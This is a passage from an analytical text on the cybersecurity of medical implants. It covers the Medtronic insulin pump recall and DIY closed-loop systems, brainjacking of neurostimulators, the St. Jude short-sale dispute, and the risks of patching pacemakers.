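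The list included all four models that Radcliffe had named nearly eight years earlier, in 2011. Medtronic (2019) credited him, Jack and Nathanael Paul for the earlier work, and Billy Rios, Jonathan Butts and Jesse Young for the recent work. According to MassDevice, which drew on Wired's reporting, Rios and Butts negotiated with Medtronic and regulators for months without getting a fix, then built a phone app to show that the flaw could kill. If that account is right, it took a vivid demonstration to get the pumps recalled, even though the basic weakness had been public for years.

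The FDA told patients that Medtronic could not update the affected pumps, so the only remedy was a new pump. Neither the agency nor the company gave a technical reason in its notice. But the recall covered the newest Paradigm models only if they had older software. Medtronic had apparently fixed the problem in later production and had no workable way to add the fix to pumps it had already sold.

Under the exchange programme, customers with a pump under warranty could swap it for a newer MiniMed 670G. Those out of warranty could buy a new pump through their insurer or pay $399 for a refurbished 670G, according to Medtronic's *Urgent Field Safety Notification*. Some patients therefore had to pay to replace a pump with a design fault. The company also assured customers that its 600 series, which includes the 670G, did not have this flaw because it used encrypted communication. In 2022, however,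 the FDA warned about a pairing weakness in the 600 series, as HealthITSecurity's *Certain Medtronic Insulin Pumps Pose Healthcare Cybersecurity Risks, FDA Says* reported. The new flaw was narrower, but it affected the 670G pumps that patients had received as replacements.

The FDA put the 2019 recall in Class II, its category for products that may cause temporary harm or are unlikely to cause serious harm. In January 2023 Medtronic sent customers another letter, *Urgent* (2023), which asked them to sign and return a form and announced that the company would discontinue the pumps that April. The letter went to people in Medtronic's records, which would be unlikely to show that a pump had passed privately from one person to another.

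### Why some patients wanted the flaw

Nextgov's *People Are Clamoring to Buy Old Insulin Pumps* (2019) describes how Doug Boss, a Texan with type 1 diabetes, already had a new pump at home when he met a stranger outside a police station to buy an obsolete Medtronic model. He wanted the older pump because it had a security flaw.

Boss was building a closed loop. A sensor under the skin estimates his glucose, and every five minutes a small computer predicts where the level is heading and tells the pump how much insulin to deliver. He still tells the system when he eats. By 2014 patients could buy the sensor and the pump but had no ready-made way to connect them. Old Medtronic pumps would accept commands from a patient's own software for the same reason they would accept them from an attacker's. Dana Lewis and Scott Leibrand published free code for such a system, OpenAPS, in 2015, and other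 volunteers produced an iPhone version called Loop. Boss had not slept properly for a decade because his glucose alarm kept waking him, but with OpenAPS he could sleep through the night.

The security terms in the two official notices of June 2019 did not fit these patients well. The FDA defined an unauthorised person as someone other than the patient, a caregiver or a health care provider, so Boss was authorised. On the same day, Medtronic told patients not to use any software it had not authorised, which included the software Boss was using. His pump could not distinguish him from a thief or a researcher.

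### What the software did for patients

The usual measure of success is time in range, the share of the day that a patient's glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. In a randomised trial of 97 children and adults, 44 used an open-source system and 53 used a pump and sensor without the automated system. Over 24 weeks, average time in range rose from 61% to 71% in the open-source group and fell from 58% to 55% in the other group. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 19), or nearly three and a half hours a day.

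Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, but the trial was too small to estimate the risk of rare accidents well. Forty-four people over 24 weeks is about 20 patient-years, so by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 15 episodes per 100 patient-years.

Observational studies include more people but provide weaker evidence. *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop* (Lum, Bailey and colleagues, 2021) followed 558 people who started using Loop. Their average time in range rose from 67% to 73%, but they were volunteers whose glucose control was already good, and the study had no comparison group. *Open-source automated insulin delivery shows comparable glycemic outcomes* (Hejla, Hawke and colleagues, 2026) compared 143 young Canadians on open-source systems with 55 on a commercial one. It found no significant difference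 in time in range, and one person in each group had an episode of severe low blood glucose. A specialist clinic had built and supported the open-source systems, so the result may not hold for a teenager following online instructions.

These comparisons suggest that most of the benefit comes from automation, not from doing it yourself. The open channel was therefore most valuable before 2016, when the FDA approved the 670G, the first commercial system of this kind in the United States. After that, it remained valuable for people who could not afford a commercial system or wanted a different sensor or glucose target.

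The clearest evidence of danger is a single reported insulin overdose that required medical attention. The patient had combined an illegally marketed glucose monitor with an unauthorised automated dosing system. The FDA warned patients against unauthorised diabetes devices in May 2019 after receiving the report. JDRF, a charity that funds diabetes research, called the warning "not unexpected", according to MedTech Dive. One report can't show how often such overdoses happen, and manual dosing causes overdoses too. Still, the case shows a hazard that authenticating the pump's commands would not remove. A closed loop sets doses from its sensor's readings, so a bad reading can produce a bad dose even if every command comes from the right sender. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* reproduced the problem with virtual patients. When its test platform fed false glucose data into an automated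 system, the insulin dose went up.

### Did closing the hole take something away?

Loopers, as users of these systems call themselves, had a serious case against the recall. An attacker had to be nearby and know the pump's serial number, and no one had confirmed an attack on any patient. Loopers, meanwhile, benefited from their systems every night. Boss told Nextgov that he was more likely to be harmed by forgetting to enter his morning coffee than by a hacker. Nobody was offering an equivalent in exchange, since the 670G required Medtronic's own sensor and software.

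Some went further and suspected that the recall was meant to stop loopers. In comments Sophos collected from a Facebook group, people complained that clinics would now have to hand back old pumps that they might otherwise have passed on to loopers. The recall probably did shrink the supply, but the evidence for that motive is weak, because outside researchers had been pressing a reluctant Medtronic to act. Diabettech's *Inside the Medtronic recall. What should we make of it?*, written from within the do-it-yourself community, also backed away from its initial suspicion of Medtronic in light of Wired's account.

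A better objection to the loopers' case is that it leaves out other patients. Every affected pump had the open channel, including those of patients who had never heard of OpenAPS and gained nothing from it. Boss could accept the risk only for himself. This justifies warning all patients and offering them replacements, but not forcing an informed adult to give up a working pump. Nobody did that. Medtronic "strongly discourages" modification, but it did not take pumps away from patients at home.

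A pump can be open to its owner's software without being open to strangers, although the loopers' case assumes it cannot. A maker can publish the commands that its pump accepts and let the patient pair a chosen app with the pump, so that the two share a secret key. The pump would then obey only the paired app. It could also enforce its own maximum dose, whatever the app requested. The randomised trial gives this idea some support, because its participants gained time in range without using pumps that were open to strangers. They used a new DANA model rather than old Medtronic pumps, and Nextgov reported that the DANA's manufacturer had consulted the looping community during development.

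Official approval has followed slowly. Tidepool, a non-profit organisation, turned Loop into an FDA-cleared product, and the agency now has rules for pumps and dosing software from different makers that are designed to work together. Clearance is of little use to patients until they can buy a compatible pump, and *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes Tidepool as still seeking partnerships with pump and sensor makers after the clearance.

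If only the maker can issue keys, authentication locks out patients as well as attackers, and does so more thoroughly than any letter about unauthorised software could. Makers have a fair reason to want that control, since they will be blamed, and perhaps sued, when someone else's program causes an overdose. But that reason concerns liability and should not be presented as a security argument. For pumps, it seems better to let patients authorise software of their choice after a clear warning, within dose limits that the software cannot change.

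### Changing your own brain-computer interface

A man who types through a BCI may want to retrain his decoder on the names, jokes and swear words he uses. His position is similar to Boss's, but easier in one respect: if the new decoder works badly, he sees the wrong words on the screen and can return to the old one, provided the device keeps a copy. A documented interface that accepts his credential would serve him well. If the decoder also moves a robotic arm or a wheelchair, a mistake could hurt someone, so the equipment needs its own limits on speed and force.

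The effects of a change are harder to judge with brain stimulation than with insulin. A looper who makes a bad change can see it in his glucose readings, which he can compare with a target range that doctors agree on. A woman who changes her own brain stimulation may have no such measurement. She has to judge the result with the brain she has just altered, and Pugh and colleagues pointed out that deep brain stimulation can change a patient's motivation and emotions. A setting that makes her feel confident could also make her confident that the setting is right. Low blood sugar clouds judgement too, but a looper can set an alarm for it, eat something and, unlike someone with an implant, take off the device and go back to injections if necessary.

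She would also have few people to compare faults with. Thousands of loopers use much the same code and report its faults to one another, but only a handful of people may share her model of implant, and each person's electrodes are in slightly different places.

None of this gives the maker sole authority over her stimulation. Patients with deep brain stimulators already adjust their own therapy within a range that a clinician has set, and the same rule would suit her. She could run her own software, and the implant would keep the stimulation within the range whatever that software did. To widen the range, she would need agreement from a clinician who had seen her at the current setting, and preferably also from someone who knew her before the stimulation began.

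## Brainjacking and the public evidence on neurostimulators

The limits a clinician sets on brain stimulation protect the patient only if nobody else can change them. Security researchers and neurosurgeons have warned since 2009 that an attacker might do so. Some philosophers think such an attack would be worse than one on a pacemaker because it could alter what the patient feels and wants. The little direct evidence about whether an attacker could gain access to a neurostimulator comes mainly from one laboratory study and two notices about device programmers.

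### Two new words

A year after Tamara Denning and Tadayoshi Kohno proposed a guardian bracelet for heart implants, they and the roboticist Yoky Matsuoka published *Neurosecurity* (2009). They defined neurosecurity as "a version of computer science security principles and methods applied to neural engineering". They considered adversaries who might alter, block or eavesdrop on neural signals, compromising their integrity, availability or confidentiality respectively. Engineers already tested neural devices for safety and ethicists already reviewed them, but neither group assumed that anyone was trying to make a device malfunction.

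In a Wired report preserved as Next Nature's *The next hacking frontier* (2009), Kohno said that "the security and privacy issues somehow seem to slip by." The report also raised the possibility that patients would hack their own stimulators to "self-prescribe" better moods or pain relief. The question of patients modifying their own devices therefore came up for brain implants before loopers raised it about insulin pumps.

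In 2016 Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, an Oxford group that included several neurosurgeons, introduced the word "brainjacking" in a paper of that name. They used it for unauthorised control of an electronic brain implant, by analogy with hijacking a vehicle, and kept "neurosecurity" for the defences. The World Economic Forum's *The neurosecurity stack* (2025) uses "neurosecurity" more broadly, applying it to wearables as well as implants and to everything from chips to cloud servers. The broader meaning suits BCIs, which depend on all of those parts, but it also makes it easy to cite a finding about a headset as if it were about an implant.

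### Blind and targeted attacks

Pycroft's group sorted possible attacks by what the attacker has to know. A blind attack requires no knowledge of the patient. The attacker might switch off the stimulation, drain the battery, copy the stored data, or try to damage tissue by overstimulating it. The patient can usually restart a stimulator that has been switched off, but a sudden stop can cause serious rebound symptoms in Parkinson's disease, essential tremor and obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the attacker permanently disables the pulse generator, the patient needs surgery.

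In a targeted attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the patient's illness and electrodes to produce a particular effect, such as worse movement, pain, a change of mood or weaker impulse control. The most elaborate version would use stimulation as a reward to train the victim to behave in a certain way. Pycroft and colleagues called this perhaps the most concerning possibility, but the attacker would need to control the implant for a long time and have a way to watch the victim. It would also work only on the few patients with electrodes in a brain area involved in reward.

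The evidence for all of these effects came from medicine, and no one had demonstrated any of them by attacking a neurostimulator. Doctors had published cases in which a poorly chosen electrode contact was followed by mania, hypersexuality or pathological gambling. Other patients had cried or laughed for no reason, or felt sudden panic. The estimates of when stimulation damages tissue came partly from experiments on cats. The firmware of most pulse generators blocks dangerous settings in normal use, and the Oxford group thought an attacker might be able to bypass that block but had not demonstrated this.

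A case report shows that an effect is possible in somebody, but not that an outsider could produce it in a chosen person, because it depends on individual anatomy and on exactly where the surgeon put the lead. The group claimed only that disrupting impulse control seemed plausible in some patients. It described the whole threat as "still likely theoretical" and found no sign that anyone had tried it.

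The group also justified publishing a list of ways to hurt people, arguing that the physiology was already in the journals and that an attacker's main difficulty would be getting access to the device, not deciding what to do with it. This is convincing for blind attacks, but it probably underrates how hard it is to choose settings for a targeted one. Even a neurologist with full records and the patient in front of her may need several visits to find a setting that has the effect she wants.

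To illustrate possible motives, the group cited a 2008 case in which attackers filled an epilepsy website with flashing images meant to trigger seizures in visitors, apparently because they found it funny. No implant was involved, but the case is a reason not to assume that attackers will always want money. The group also noted that device failures are fairly common and that hospitals rarely examine a failed device, so a covert attack on a neurostimulator could easily be mistaken for a fault.

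### The Leuven neurostimulator

Two years later, Marin, Singelée and colleagues (2018) at KU Leuven in Belgium provided evidence about access in *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators*. The team, some of whom had examined defibrillators in 2016, studied a widely used commercial neurostimulator from a leading manufacturer, which they did not name. They worked out its message format the same way they had for the defibrillators.

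The messages were neither encrypted nor authenticated. According to The Morning Paper's *Securing wireless neurostimulators*, the team could change any of the device's settings by resending a clinician's earlier messages or composing its own. Halperin's group had found the same weakness in a defibrillator ten years earlier.

The conditions were also similar to those of 2008. The study's conclusion, as quoted by Boing Boing (2018), describes a "short-range communication channel", so an attacker would need to get equipment close to the patient's chest. The team took control of a device, not anybody's brain. Its warnings that an attacker could stop a patient from speaking or moving, damage the brain or even endanger life are inferences from what the device can deliver. The study supplied the evidence about access that the Oxford argument lacked, but added none for or against its claims about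 mood and impulse.

Because the paper doesn't name the maker, patients and their doctors couldn't check whether an implant was the affected model, and outsiders can't tell from the paper whether anyone has fixed it.

Marin and colleagues also proposed a remedy particularly suited to brain implants. The implant and the programmer create a new secret key for each session, so neither has to hold one in advance. The key must be unpredictable, but implants usually lack dedicated hardware for producing random numbers. The team instead used a neurostimulator's electrodes to measure voltages around the neurons, and processed the least significant digits of the readings into random bits. Measuring this signal requires direct contact with the brain, whereas a pulse can be estimated with a camera.

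The team, whose example recordings came from a mouse, estimated about 0.91 bits of entropy, a measure of unpredictability, for each bit produced. A 128-bit key made this way would hold about 0.91 × 128 ≈ 116 bits of entropy. Because this measure is an average, it overstates the protection if some keys are much more likely than others. A careful designer would therefore collect extra bits and condense them into the key.

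The implant then passes the key to the programmer as a very weak electrical signal through its own metal case and the patient's skin. The programmer has to touch the patient for about a second and a half, and the signal can't be read from a few centimetres away. The Lisbon cardiologist would therefore need nothing from Oslo. The scheme needs only minor hardware changes, and the team built a proof of concept.

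Like other touch-based schemes, this one gives access to anyone who gets close enough. The team assumed that a patient would notice a stranger touching her for that long, which is usually reasonable. But with a brain implant, relatives and partners have more reason than strangers to want to influence how she feels.

### Two notices about programmers

The other public findings concern equipment in the clinic. N'Vision was a portable Medtronic programmer for neurostimulators and implanted drug pumps. Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts, who also studied Medtronic's insulin pumps, reported that the programmer's removable memory card could hold unencrypted patient information. The US authorities published their report in May 2018. The trade newsletter Neurotech Reports called the weakness "certainly not life-threatening".

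CISA's *Medtronic N'Vision Clinician Programmer (Update A)* (2018) then added a more serious flaw. A person who got hold of the card could alter its software, and the programmer would run the altered version. This flaw scored 6.3 out of 10, against 4.6 for the exposed data. CISA rated the possible loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as high, but the score stayed lower because an attack required physical access and someone to insert the card. Nobody had shown a corrupted N'Vision changing a patient's stimulation, although clinicians use the programmer to do this. Medtronic had not developed a product update and told hospitals to guard the cards and return old ones.

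The Leuven scheme would not have helped here, because the clinician would hold the corrupted programmer against the patient's skin herself.

Pycroft's group had also noticed that makers were replacing their own programming devices with apps on ordinary tablets, and had warned that attackers might reach implants through flaws in those tablets. In November 2020, Medtronic (2020) disclosed such a flaw in the Samsung tablets on which clinicians ran its programming apps. If a clinician visited a malicious website in Chrome, an intruder could exploit the flaw and might then control the tablet and alter device settings over the internet. The affected apps programmed implants for Parkinson's disease, epilepsy, obsessive-compulsive disorder and chronic pain, among other conditions.

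In this case an attacker did not need to be near the patient, though the tablet would presumably have had to be connected to an implant for the intruder to change anything. Medtronic had observed no attacks or harm. The fix was to update the browser to version 77 or later, and company staff would check the tablets over the following weeks. This was far easier than repairing a flaw in an implant. But Google had released version 77 in September 2019, so some tablets may have gone more than a year without a free update that took five minutes.

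### Few advisories, and the newest are for wearables

There are few public advisories about implanted neurostimulators, and we found none newer than the 2020 bulletin. Cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve in far more people, have also had little security scrutiny. *Cochlear implant-specific risks should be considered, when assessing the quality of life* (2022) describes hacking them as theoretically possible but unlikely in practice, and its author knew of no published countermeasures.

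Two non-implanted stimulators received advisories in August 2026. One is the Flow FL-100, a headset that doctors prescribe for treating depression at home, according to Security Arsenal's *CVE-2026-18164* (2026). NIST's *CVE-2026-18164 Detail* records that every unit accepted the same undocumented built-in credential, so anyone within Bluetooth range could change the stimulation. Blue Goat Cyber, which reproduces the text of the official advisory, adds that an attacker could override the safety limits. OffSeq lists a fix dated July 2026 but states in the same entry that no official remedy is documented.

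The other device, a vagus nerve stimulator from the Lithuanian company Pulsetto, is a wearable, according to Security Arsenal (2026). Lutra Security's *Pulsetto Vagus Nerve Stimulator Hidden Functionality* (2026) reports that the device carried out hidden commands without authentication and that Pulsetto had not responded to CISA's requests to work on the problem.

These flaws are not direct evidence about implants, whose makers face stricter review. They do show that in 2026 companies were still selling devices that send current into the nervous system without reliably checking who was in control. The short list of known flaws in implants is not evidence that they are secure. The only team publicly known to have taken apart a commercial neurostimulator in this way found no protection on its radio link.

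### Is it different in kind from hacking a heart?

Some philosophers argue that an attacker who gained access to a neurostimulator could do a different kind of harm from one who attacked a pacemaker. Stimulation can change a person's mood, impulses or movement, and she may not recognise that the change comes from outside. Whoever controls the stimulation can therefore interfere with how she makes decisions, which harms her autonomy as well as her health.

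Pugh and colleagues distinguish practical autonomy, the ability to carry out one's plans, from decisional autonomy, the ability to make decisions in light of one's own desires and plans. They find little new in the threat brainjacking poses to practical autonomy. Switching off the stimulator of a man with Parkinson's disease stops him from doing what he meant to do that day, but so does tampering with a heart patient's pacemaker. If brainjacking raises a distinct problem, it must be because of its effect on decisional autonomy.

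Philosophers disagree about when a decision is a person's own. On what Pugh's group calls internalist accounts, a decision is a person's own if she endorses the desire behind it when she reflects. On externalist accounts, it also matters how she came to have the desire. If an attacker gave a woman an urge to gamble, and the stimulation also made her cheerful enough to approve of the urge, an internalist would seem forced to count the gambling as her own choice. That conclusion is hard to accept, which is a good reason to think that the history of a desire matters.

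Considering how a desire arose gives less comfortable answers in another of the invented cases from Pugh's group. Betty has severe anorexia and a stimulator that helps her eat. She wants to stop the treatment because she regards the illness as part of who she is, and her parents wonder whether they could take control of the device. Forced stimulation might make her better at weighing her choices, and she might then sincerely endorse eating, yet still object to how she came to want it. The group leaves the case open. The decision should rest with Betty's doctors and, if necessary, a court, and should not depend on whether the implant accepts her parents' commands.

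Marcello Ienca and Pim Haselager had raised a related puzzle in 2016, in *Hacking the brain*. They wrote mainly about BCIs because researchers had already demonstrated attacks on them, such as extracting private information from users of EEG headsets. In a passage that Pugh's group quotes, they observe that a hacked BCI user may have less autonomy than other users but still more than an equally impaired person with no BCI. This is surely right for a woman whose speech interface an attacker occasionally interrupts, but it does not apply well to devices with write access. A brainjacked patient may move freely but decide badly, whereas someone with an untreated tremor has lost practical autonomy but still makes her own decisions, and there is no obvious way to weigh one loss against the other.

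The weakest premise is that the victim wouldn't notice. Some patients notice the effects of ordinary stimulation and report feeling estranged from themselves. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a woman with a closed-loop stimulator for depression who attends a close friend's funeral and realises that she isn't really sad. In this example, which extends a real case, she can tell that something is wrong. A patient would notice within minutes if her tremor treatment stopped, but she might miss a slow lift in mood, and her family might see it first. The premise therefore holds for some effects and some people, but there seems to be no good estimate of how many.

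Sceptics also reply that today's stimulation is coarse. An electrode affects large numbers of cells at once and cannot insert a belief or a plan. Martini and Kemper (2022), in *Cybersicherheit von Gehirn-Computer-Schnittstellen*, a German legal review, place the remote steering of people in the distant future, though they think many simpler attacks are possible now. Some warnings go far beyond the evidence. After reviewing existing stimulators with Oxford neurosurgeons, the security company Kaspersky (2018) warned that attackers might one day alter or erase memories, but this was a forecast about implants still in research.

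This reply refutes the idea of a remote-controlled person, but the argument about autonomy does not depend on that idea, because a coarse effect can still impair decisions. Alcohol, for example, makes people decide badly without steering them towards any particular decision.

Drugs provide a better objection. The dopamine agonists that doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease are strongly associated with gambling and hypersexuality, and one benefit of deep brain stimulation is that patients can often take less of them. These effects can therefore occur without electricity or hacking. Brainjacking also has a precedent in spiking someone's drink, and Pugh's group compares a brainjacked person to someone who is involuntarily intoxicated. But spiking a drink also differs from stopping a heart, so the objection doesn't undermine the contrast with pacemakers.

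Someone who hacked a pacemaker could also control a patient's decisions, by threatening to switch the device off. The patient would know she was acting under threat, and her judgement would still be her own.

Pugh's group also argues from the idea of freedom from domination. On this view, a slave with a kind owner is unfree because the owner could interfere at any time, and the mere possibility of brainjacking likewise takes away some of a patient's freedom. This is a serious reason to secure stimulators, but it isn't specific to the brain. Anyone who could stop a woman's heart at will also has power over her, as does a manufacturer with a valid key to her implant.

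### A mood change with no attacker

A neurologist treating a woman with Parkinson's disease might save the wrong setting on her neurostimulator by mistake. Over the next week, she could become elated, sleep three hours a night, spend her savings on a boat and tell her husband that she has never felt better. An intruder who stored the same setting would cause the same stimulation and the same effects.

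If her decisions were not fully her own in the second case, it is hard to see how they could have been in the first. Some philosophers accept that the two cases differ. On strictly relational accounts, people lose their autonomy only when, in a line Pugh's group quotes from Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, "someone else illegitimately infringed upon their rights". Pugh's group finds this too strong, since compulsions caused by illness also seem to rob people of control. The settings error supports their objection, because the neurologist's good intentions do not mean that the woman bought the boat with a clear head.

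The intruder wrongs the patient in a way that the careless neurologist does not, but he would wrong her in the same way by tampering with a pacemaker. The claim that brainjacking differs in kind therefore conflates two injuries. The stimulation damages her judgement whether or not there is an attacker, and the attacker violates her whichever organ he reaches. In brainjacking she suffers both injuries, which makes it worse than most attacks on implants but does not put it in a moral category of its own.

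A real case retold by Pugh's group shows how much it matters who chose a stimulator's settings. The patient's stimulator relieved severe disability but caused mania that doctors could not treat. While he was competent, they asked him to choose between living with the stimulation in a psychiatric ward and being bedridden for the rest of his life. He chose the stimulation. His later decisions may have been as impaired as those of any brainjacking victim, but he had chosen to live with that impairment.

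*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* proposes that neurotechnology should detect, signal and stop any unauthorised alteration of brain function. Such a system might catch an intruder, but it would miss a neurologist's mistake, because the neurologist's command is authorised. A better design would report every change of setting to the patient and also to a relative or nurse the patient has chosen, since the patient may feel too well to worry. It should also make the old setting easy to restore.

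The NATO Association of Canada criticizes current device rules for treating security as a matter of data protection and functional safety and leaving out brainjacking. Regulators could cover most of the problem without a special rule if they counted a week of mania as a safety failure, regardless of who caused it.

Afterwards the woman, and perhaps her bank or the police, will want to know what happened. In another of the Pugh group's cases, stimulation makes Carl hypersexual, so he uses it only at home, until an attacker switches it on while he is in town and he harasses someone. Carl is hard to blame because he had taken precautions, but he can use that defence only because investigators established that there was an attack. The group warns that if brainjacking became common and hard to detect, patients could no longer be sure which of their actions were their own. With a stimulator like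 the one in Leuven, which did not authenticate its messages, a log could not show whether the neurologist, an intruder, or a patient who later regretted buying the boat had changed the setting.

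## Patching a device inside a body

Medtronic needed more than two years to patch some of the defibrillators with the Conexus flaws, and it never found a way to patch its old MiniMed pumps. Part of the difficulty is that if a pacemaker fails during an update, a surgeon may have to take it out of the patient's chest.

### What makers mean by a fix

A manufacturer that announces a fix may have changed the implant, changed something outside the body, asked people to behave differently, or offered a replacement, but only some of these remove the flaw.

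A firmware update changes the implant itself, so the protection works wherever the patient is. To install one on the heart implants that Abbott acquired from St. Jude Medical, a clinician has to hold a wand over the patient's chest for about three minutes, and this cannot be done remotely. Updating a home monitor or the maker's servers is far easier, because the maker can send the change overnight to every unit that is online. But this leaves the implant itself vulnerable to an attacker who uses another route.

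Asking people to change their behaviour is the remedy that costs the maker least, but it is also the least reliable. Some of Abbott's older defibrillators, the Current and Promote families, could not accept new firmware. Abbott told doctors in *Battery Performance Alert and Cybersecurity Firmware Updates* (2018) that they could permanently switch off the radio in these devices, which would also stop the patient's home monitor from reaching the implant. Abbott advised against this for most patients, citing studies that linked home monitoring to better survival.

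Removing the device eliminates the flaw but requires surgery. The same notice covered a battery defect that could drain some defibrillators early. Abbott advised against preventive replacement even for those patients, because surgical complications were more common than harm from the defect. If a confirmed hardware fault does not justify surgery, a security flaw that no criminal is known to have used rarely will.

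### The St. Jude case

In April 2016 St. Jude Medical, one of the world's largest makers of heart implants, agreed to sell itself to Abbott for $25 billion. On 25 August the investment firm Muddy Waters announced that it had bet against St. Jude's shares because hackers could attack the company's heart devices. Its information came from MedSec, a security company that had examined implants from several large makers and then contacted Muddy Waters, according to *St. Jude Medical Could Have a Major Cybersecurity Problem* (Newmarker, 2016).

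Muddy Waters had sold St. Jude's stock short. Fortune's *Medical Supplier St. Jude Is Suing Short Seller Muddy Waters* (2016) explains that a short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back for less before returning them. MedSec had arranged to share in the bet. Muddy Waters argued that St. Jude should recall its devices and predicted that the company would lose close to half its revenue for about two years, Fierce Biotech reported. The shares fell by as much as 10% that day and closed about 5% down.

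St. Jude called the report false and misleading, and some independent experts also doubted it. Kevin Fu of the University of Michigan, one of the inventors of the guardian bracelet for heart implants, said his team could produce the same error messages that MedSec had presented as evidence, with no security flaw involved. He called the report "inconclusive" rather than false (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*). On 7 September St. Jude sued both firms, alleging false statements, conspiracy and market manipulation (MD+DI, 2016, *St. Jude Medical Strikes Back*).

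The defendants answered in October with a report from another security company, Bishop Fox. Its testers had attacked the devices from about three metres away and found that a hacker could use St. Jude's home monitor, Merlin@home, to make an implant stop treatment or shock the patient. They estimated that better equipment might extend the range to 30 metres. Bishop Fox was helping one side in the lawsuit, so its report alone would not have settled the dispute. The FDA, which was still investigating, told patients to keep using the devices because the benefits far outweighed any security risk, according to a Reuters story in the Lincoln Daily News.

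On 9 January 2017, the FDA confirmed the central claim that an intruder could use the home monitor to reach a patient's implant and change its programming, which could drain the battery or cause incorrect pacing or shocks (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). St. Jude released a patch, which the monitors installed automatically if patients left them connected.

In April the FDA sent a warning letter to Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude. The FDA faulted the company for not fully investigating the risks, a criticism Fischer (2017) also reported. According to the letter, St. Jude had commissioned an outside security assessment in 2014 and had not properly incorporated the findings into its own risk ratings.

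New firmware for the pacemakers followed on 28 August 2017, a year after the short sale. CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) credited MedSec with finding the flaws. Unlike the Conexus defibrillators, these pacemakers had an authentication check for commands, but a skilled attacker nearby could bypass it. CISA rated that flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10. The pacemakers also did not limit requests to wake their radios, so an attacker could drain the battery (5.3), and two older families transmitted patient information unencrypted (3.1). An outside security firm verified that the new firmware dealt with the flaws.

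The lawsuit still continued. Abbott had settled it by April 2018, when the defibrillators got their own update, according to a later item listed with Medtech Insight's *Despite US FDA Alert, Abbott-Muddy Waters Lawsuit Continues* (2017).

### Was the short sale justified?

Security researchers usually tell the manufacturer about a flaw first and publish once a fix exists or a deadline passes. St. Jude's chief executive, Michael Rousseau, accused MedSec and Muddy Waters of bypassing this process and trying to profit by frightening patients. His complaint has some force, because patients learned that their implants were insecure more than four months before anyone could do anything about it. A short seller also needs the share price to fall soon, and a false alarm can cause that as well as a true one. The security expert Robert Graham thought that the report was meant to scare investors and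 contained outright lies. The profit motive made a largely correct finding harder to believe, which did not help patients.

MedSec argued in its defence that St. Jude would have buried a private report. That fear had some basis. Woods, Coravos and Corman (2019) note in *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* that many manufacturers have threatened researchers with legal action, and St. Jude had already failed to act properly on an assessment it had paid for. Abbott and Muddy Waters were still arguing about advance notice in 2017. According to the Star Tribune's *Muddy Waters takes to Twitter in latest dispute with Abbott Labs*, Abbott said it only wanted to be told before Muddy Waters discussed flaws with government agencies, while Muddy Waters called that a gag on a whistleblower.

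The dates only modestly support the idea that publicity led to faster fixes. St. Jude patched its monitors 137 days after the short sale. Animas, which was told privately about the flaws in its insulin pump, had protective measures ready in 153 days. But Animas cooperated, while the researchers who negotiated privately with Medtronic over its pumps made no progress for months.

Reporting the flaws privately to St. Jude and the FDA at the same time, with a fixed publication date, would probably have served patients better than either secrecy or a short sale. St. Jude could not have suppressed the report, because publication would not have required its consent. But MedSec would have given up its profit, and research that takes months and requires expensive implants would need another source of funding. Makers could provide it by paying for such reports themselves.

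### Fourteen dead pacemakers

The 2017 pacemaker update could itself break the device. While the new firmware loads, the pacemaker runs in a back-up mode that keeps the heart at 67 beats a minute or more, and afterwards it should return to its old settings. Abbott's *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017) gave doctors expected failure rates based on earlier updates. Multiplying those rates by the 465,000 affected devices implanted in the United States (American Hospital Association, 2017) gives the expected number of failures.

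| What goes wrong | Expected rate | Expected cases if all 465,000 patients update |
|---|---|---|
| Update is incomplete and the old firmware reloads | 0.161% | about 749 |
| Programmed settings are lost | 0.023% | about 107 |
| Pacemaker stops working completely | 0.003% | about 14 |

The 14 dead pacemakers are the serious problem. The first two outcomes are mostly a nuisance, because a patient whose old firmware reloads is no worse off than before, and a clinician who has printed out the settings can re-enter them.

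Let *r* be the chance that the update kills the pacemaker and *U* the harm if it does. Let *p* be the chance that, during the device's remaining life, somebody carries out an attack that the update would have prevented, and *A* the harm from that attack. Ignoring the smaller risks, updating is worthwhile when *pA* > *rU*, or

*p* > *r* × (*U*/*A*).

If the two harms are equally bad, the threshold is *r*, or about 1 in 33,000. For a pacemaker with six years left, that is 1 in 200,000 a year. Across all 465,000 patients, that rate would mean two or three harmful attacks every year. Nobody has confirmed one, so on this assumption a doctor could reasonably have left the pacemaker unpatched.

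But the harms usually aren't equal. An update fails in a clinic, where the staff know what caused the failure. If the patient's heart can keep beating without the pacemaker, the failure means an unplanned operation. An attacker could strike when she is alone and choose settings that do more harm than stopping the device. If a failed update is a twentieth as bad as an attack, the threshold drops to about 1 in 670,000, and one harmful attack among the 465,000 patients over the life of their devices would justify updating everyone.

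The calculation is different for patients who depend on pacing for nearly every heartbeat. A failed update in an ordinary consulting room could kill them within minutes, so *U* is close to *A* and the threshold goes back up to 1 in 33,000. But these patients also have the most to lose from an attack, so it makes sense to update them somewhere safer. Abbott suggested that doctors consider a facility with temporary pacing and a replacement generator at hand. This makes a failed update survivable and lowers the threshold again.

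An update is also less worthwhile for an older device, because the patient takes on the update's whole risk at once but reduces the risk of attack only for the device's remaining years. A patient whose battery will run out in a year avoids only a sixth as much exposure as one with six years left, and her next pacemaker will have the new firmware anyway.

All of this depends on a believable value for *r*. By the rule of three, Abbott would need about 100,000 updates with no dead devices to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate was below 0.003%. A BCI company with 20 users could update every device successfully and still not rule out a failure rate of 15%. It would have to rely on bench tests and on a fallback mode, a simple, tested therapy that the device returns to if something goes wrong. For a BCI that only records, the fallback could be the previous firmware. A bad update might leave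 the user without speech for an afternoon, which is serious, but the engineers would have time to fix it.

### Three patients in four

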